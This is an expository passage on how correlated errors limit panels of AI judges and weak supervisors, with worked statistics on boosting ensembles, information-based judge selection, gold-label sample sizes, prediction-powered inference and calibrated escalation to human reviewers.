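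Burns and colleagues ran one test in which the supervisor and the students had been trained in quite different ways. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier, which classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. The students used features from DINO models, which had been trained on images without labels. One student reached 60.7%, recovering 58% of the gap, and the other reached 64.2%, recovering 42%. GPT-4 typically recovered about as much on language tasks when its supervisor had the same pretraining data. But the tasks, models and gap sizes all differed, so the similar percentages don't show that sharing pretraining data was harmless.

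## Choosing supervisors with different errors and checking them against known answers

Shared mistakes can survive both a majority vote and training on pseudolabels, so people who rely on imperfect supervisors have good reason to look for ones whose errors differ. They need gold labels to check whether the errors actually differ.

### What might make errors differ

Using models from different developers is the easiest option, but the evidence for it is mixed. Kohli found that a panel with one judge per family was no more independent than other panels of the same size. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu found a clearer difference between same-family and cross-family pairs when 12 models answered medical questions. The correlation between the hidden scores that determine whether each model errs was about 0.7 to 0.8 within a family and 0.4 to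 0.5 across families. For two models that are each wrong half the time, hidden correlations of 0.75 and 0.45 would correspond to correlations between the errors themselves (phi) of 0.54 and 0.30. But ten of the eleven same-family pairs were OpenAI models, so the result may reflect that company's models more than families in general.

Image classifiers and small language models made less correlated errors when their training differed more, but it is still unknown how much a different training corpus would change a large model's errors.

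Jury theory strongly supports showing each judge different evidence. Zhou and Lin's experiment shows the value of good evidence, but it doesn't test whether giving judges different evidence helps, because they gave all their judges the same reference passage.

Specialist judges might also help, for example if one checked calculations and another checked citations. The nearest test is Rao and Callison-Burch's, but its decision models differed from the language models in design rather than speciality.

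Mistakes seem to be less correlated among people than among models. Kohli's samples of ten human labels per item had 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three inference datasets. That implies an average phi of 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the nine models. This comparison favours people, and it leaves out the correlation between people and models, which matters most for a mixed panel.

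If a person's errors were unrelated to the models' errors, and all judges had equal error rates and equal votes, adding that person to Kohli's nine judges on MNLI would raise the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 2.62. Adding a tenth model like the others would raise it only to 2.21. A panel of that person and two of the models would have 2.38 effective votes, more than all nine models.

### Training weak supervisors to differ

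Developers can also train supervisors to correct one another's mistakes. Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *EnsemW2S*, did this with boosting, an older method that trains classifiers one after another and makes each concentrate on what the earlier ones got wrong. They applied it to individual tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model produces:

1. Train a copy of a small language model on questions with true answers.
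2. Give more weight to the answer tokens that this copy, or "expert", gets wrong.
3. Sample training tokens according to these weights and train another expert on them.
4. Repeat for up to five experts, then average their predictions for each token, with more weight on the more accurate experts.

An expert's weight is its log-odds of predicting a token correctly minus the original model's log-odds. Training stops if a new expert does no better on the reweighted tokens than the original model did on the unweighted ones.

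In one set of tests, the experts, with 3 billion parameters each, learned from easy questions and then answered hard ones. A student with 7 billion parameters learned from the true answers to the easy questions and the experts' answers to the hard ones. The table gives accuracy on hard questions from two general question sets, ARC and Quartz, and one set of mathematics problems.

| | ARC | Quartz | Mathematics |
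|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 43.0% | 81.0% | 33.0% |
| Ensemble of experts | 45.8% | 82.0% | 37.0% |
| Student with easy questions only | 45.4% | 82.5% | 49.0% |
| Student of one expert | 45.4% | 83.3% | 55.9% |
| Student of the ensemble | 46.7% | 85.7% | 59.7% |
| Student with true answers to hard questions | 51.2% | 87.5% | 60.9% |

Replacing one expert with the ensemble improved the student by 1.3 to 3.9 percentage points. On ARC, one expert's pseudolabels didn't improve the student beyond what it learned from the easy questions, while the ensemble's improved it slightly. When the researchers divided the questions at random instead of by difficulty, the student gained 2.0 to 3.2 points.

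These accuracies don't measure how much the experts' errors differed. All the experts began as the same pretrained model and learned from the same labelled questions, so boosting could correct only mistakes they made on those questions. A shortcut that gives the right answer to every easy question would never count as an error, even if it fails on the hard ones.

### Choosing judges that complement one another

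A judge's accuracy is a poor predictor of how much it will improve a panel. Consider again two judges, A and B, who are each right on 80% of yes-or-no items and whose errors have a phi of 0.5. They are both right on 72% of items, both wrong on 12%, and disagree on the other 16%. A third judge can affect the majority verdict only on that 16%.

| Third judge | Its accuracy on all items | Its accuracy where A and B split | Majority's accuracy |
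|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of A | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Better judge with similar errors | 85% | 50% | 80% |
| Judge with independent errors | 70% | 70% | 83.2% |

The least accurate candidate improves the panel most. Any judge that is better than chance and makes independent errors would improve it more than the copy of A would.

The 85% judge would be more useful under a different voting rule. In this example, it is right on every item that A and B both get right, on half of the items where they split, and on 5 of every 12 that they both get wrong. It is right whenever it disagrees with both of them. Following it alone would give 85% accuracy, better than any of the three majorities.

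Turkmen and colleagues measure a panel's value by mutual information, the amount by which its votes reduce uncertainty about the true answer. If the two answers are equally likely beforehand, that uncertainty is one bit, and a judge that is right 80% of the time removes 0.28 bits of it. They prove that if errors are independent, the most accurate k judges always make the best panel of size k. If errors are correlated but unrelated to which answer is true, adding judge j to a panel S contributes

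I(Y; Xj) − I(Xj; XS) + I(Ej; ES),

where Y is the true answer, X stands for votes, E for error records, and I for the information that one quantity carries about another. The first term rewards accuracy and the second penalises votes that the panel could already predict. The third corrects the second for the part of this overlap that comes from related errors. Its plus sign doesn't make shared mistakes an advantage, because they also increase the penalty. For an exact copy of a judge with 80% accuracy, the terms are 0.28 − 1 + 0.72 = 0.

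In the example with A and B, the independent judge adds 0.07 bits of mutual information and the 85% judge adds 0.16. The measure favours the 85% judge even though adding that judge would not improve a majority vote. This is because mutual information reflects what the best possible rule could do with the votes. Turkmen and colleagues therefore pair their selection method with a lookup rule, which gives, for each pattern of votes, the answer that was more often correct when that pattern occurred among labelled questions.

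Their method starts with the most informative model and repeatedly adds the one that contributes most to those already chosen. They tested it on medical questions and on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, after converting each question to yes-or-no form. The table gives average error rates under the lookup rule.

| | Medical questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 17.1% | 15.1% |
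| Five most accurate models | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| Five chosen by information | 16.3% | 14.2% |
| Five chosen without the error term | 17.3% | 14.9% |
| All models (12 or 13) | 18.8% | 17.1% |

In one run on the medical questions, the method chose Gemini 2.5 Flash (72.9% accuracy) over GPT-4o (80.4%). Without the third term, it chose models that were different but weak, including one with 66% accuracy, so selecting for disagreement alone can make a panel worse.

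The improvement over the five most accurate models was only 0.7 points on each set, and it depended on thousands of labels. The researchers used about 6,700 labelled queries to choose medical panels and build the lookup tables. Even that many queries were too few for the full panel of 12, which can produce 4,096 patterns of votes. On film reviews, where the average hidden correlation was 0.90, choosing models carefully made little difference.

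Turkmen and colleagues also prove that, if all models are equally accurate and equally correlated, no voting rule can reduce the error rate below a certain floor, however many models vote and even if the rule accounts for their correlation. This floor is the same as the one for majority voting in the common-factor model of AI committees. With the medical pool's average accuracy of 74.6% and average hidden correlation of 0.55, the floor is 18.6%, which is higher than the error rate of the best single model.

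### How many gold labels reveal a correlation

Measuring phi for one pair of judges takes hundreds of gold labels. For two judges with the same error rate p, the standard large-sample formula for the variance of an estimate from n items is

[1 − φ² + φ(1 + φ²/2)c − 1.5φ²c] / n, where c = (1 − 2p)² / [p(1 − p)],

and φ is the true phi. Multiplying the square root of this variance by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error. If the true phi is 0.5, the numbers of labelled items needed are approximately:

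| Each judge's error rate | Margin of 0.2 | Margin of 0.1 | Margin of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 110 | 450 | 1,800 |
| 10% | 200 | 800 | 3,200 |
| 5% | 380 | 1,500 | 6,100 |

A margin of error of 0.1 is enough to distinguish a phi of 0.5 from one of 0.3, but not from one of 0.45. Measuring phi for accurate judges takes larger samples because they make few errors to compare. If two judges each have an error rate of 5% and their phi is 0.5, a sample of 1,500 items would contain only about 39 shared errors.

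The average phi of a whole panel is easier to measure because it combines many pairs. On 1,000 MNLI items, Kohli's 95% interval for the effective number of votes was 2.07 to 2.31, which corresponds to an average phi between 0.36 and 0.42. With only 100 items, the interval for phi would be about three times as wide, or 0.30 to 0.48, which would still be enough to show that the nine judges were worth only about two or three votes.

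Labels also allow a direct estimate of the majority's error rate, which phi doesn't determine. About 250 labelled items are enough to estimate an accuracy of 80% to within five percentage points. In the 85/20 panel, whose nine judges are each usually wrong on the same fifth of items, a sample of that size would include six or seven unanimous mistakes. Nine independent judges with the same average accuracy would all be wrong on only about one item in 95,000, so even one unanimous mistake would be a warning that the judges' errors weren't independent, if the gold label was right.

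*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) corrects statistical estimates by comparing several imperfect sources instead of using true labels. It assumes that the sources' errors are independent given the truth and observable features of each item, such as its difficulty. That assumption fails if several models share a misconception that the observed features don't capture. Li and Cai's two worlds show that unlabelled data sometimes can't expose such a mistake, so true labels may be needed to find it.

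### How far a judge can stretch gold labels

People often use a judge to estimate how well another model performs, and correct that estimate with a small labelled sample. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of 100,000 answers, and on 200 labelled answers it accepts five percentage points more than it should. The corrected estimate of the model's accuracy is 75%. This correction, called prediction-powered inference, removes the judge's bias, but the estimate of that bias is only as precise as 200 labels allow.

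Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many labels a judge can save. Let ρ now be the correlation between the judge's right-or-wrong verdicts and the gold ones. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, n gold labels can do the work of at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. If the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are, then ρ² can't exceed one half. The judge can therefore save at most half of the labels.

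The actual saving depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. For example, a model's answers and a judge's verdicts might each be right 90% of the time. If the judge's only mistakes are rejecting right answers, each gold label is worth 1.8 gold labels used without the judge. If half of its mistakes are accepting wrong answers, the figure is 1.25. If all of them are, the judge accepts every answer and saves no labels.

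The limit applies to any source of verdicts, including a panel, when the estimates are unbiased and come from randomly chosen items scored right or wrong. A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model can save more. If it makes half as many, for example, the limit rises from two to four. Judges may therefore be much more useful where checking an answer is easier than producing one.

In Dorner and colleagues' tests on MMLU, adding a model's judgments made each gold label worth less than two gold labels alone, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its firm answers helped somewhat. The gain can be close to zero. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), judges' scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in workers' ratings, so adding those scores could make each worker's rating worth at most about 1.09 ratings.

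Without the correction, a judge can rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose a judge answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and two models with accuracies of 85% and 90% also get all of those questions right. The judge marks an answer correct when it matches the judge's own. The 85% model then scores 95%, because it gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 15% of the questions. The 90% model does so on 10% of the questions, so it scores 90%.

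### Passing on uncertain cases

Gold labels can also show when a judge is reliable enough to use. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a system that predicts which of two responses most people would prefer. A cheap model gives a verdict if it is confident enough, and otherwise passes the item to a stronger model. If no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict, and the user can send the item to a person.

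The user sets a target, such as 90% agreement with the human majority, and a permitted chance of missing it, such as 10%. The system then finds a confidence threshold for each model, typically using 500 human-labelled items:

1. Start with a strict threshold that only the most confident verdicts pass.
2. Count how often these verdicts disagree with people, and calculate an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement.
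3. If this limit meets the target, relax the threshold and repeat. Stop at the first threshold that fails and use the previous one.

With these settings, a threshold with 100 confident verdicts can qualify only if at most five of them differ from the human labels. If fewer than 22 labelled items pass a threshold, it can't qualify even if every verdict matches the human label.

To estimate a model's confidence, Jung and colleagues prompt it several times, each time with examples of a different annotator's choices, and average the probabilities it gives. This "simulated annotators" method reduced GPT-4's average calibration error, the gap between confidence and actual agreement, from 0.217 to 0.095 on one dataset. But examples with random labels reduced it to 0.113, so most of the improvement came from varying the prompt rather than imitating real annotators.

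In a test on summaries of online posts, the system judged 56% of items and met its target of 90% agreement with people in 91% of 1,000 random trials. In a test on chatbot responses, it judged 63% of items and met a target of 85% equally often. GPT-4 alone agreed with people on about 78% of the chatbot items. People agreed with one another less often on the items that the system left unjudged, so one person's answer might not settle them.

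This guarantee doesn't require independent errors. If the nine judges in the 85/20 panel used unanimity as their measure of confidence, 12.7% of their unanimous verdicts would be wrong. With a calibration sample large enough to show this, the system would reject a 90% accuracy target and leave every item to people. Correlated errors would reduce the number of items the system could judge, but they wouldn't inflate its stated accuracy.

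The method requires the labelled items to come from the same distribution as later ones. Jung and colleagues tested a modest departure from this by calibrating on responses from some chatbots and judging responses from others. The system still met its targets in more than 90% of trials. They did not test a model that deliberately produces responses to fool the judge.

The method also relies on confidence rising with agreement. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) reports that this relationship can fail on new data, and *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) finds such a failure with Qwen2.5-72B. For a single judge, the step-by-step test should still limit the chance of choosing a bad threshold, but it may stop too early and leave many items unjudged.

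Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the average over all verdicts. A judge could get every item of one kind wrong and still meet a 90% target if those items made up 5% of its verdicts. Dorner and colleagues add that abstaining can bias comparisons between models if the judge abstains more often on some models' responses than on others'. Because the target is agreement with the human majority, a mistake that people and judges share, such as preferring a longer but worse response, would count as a success.
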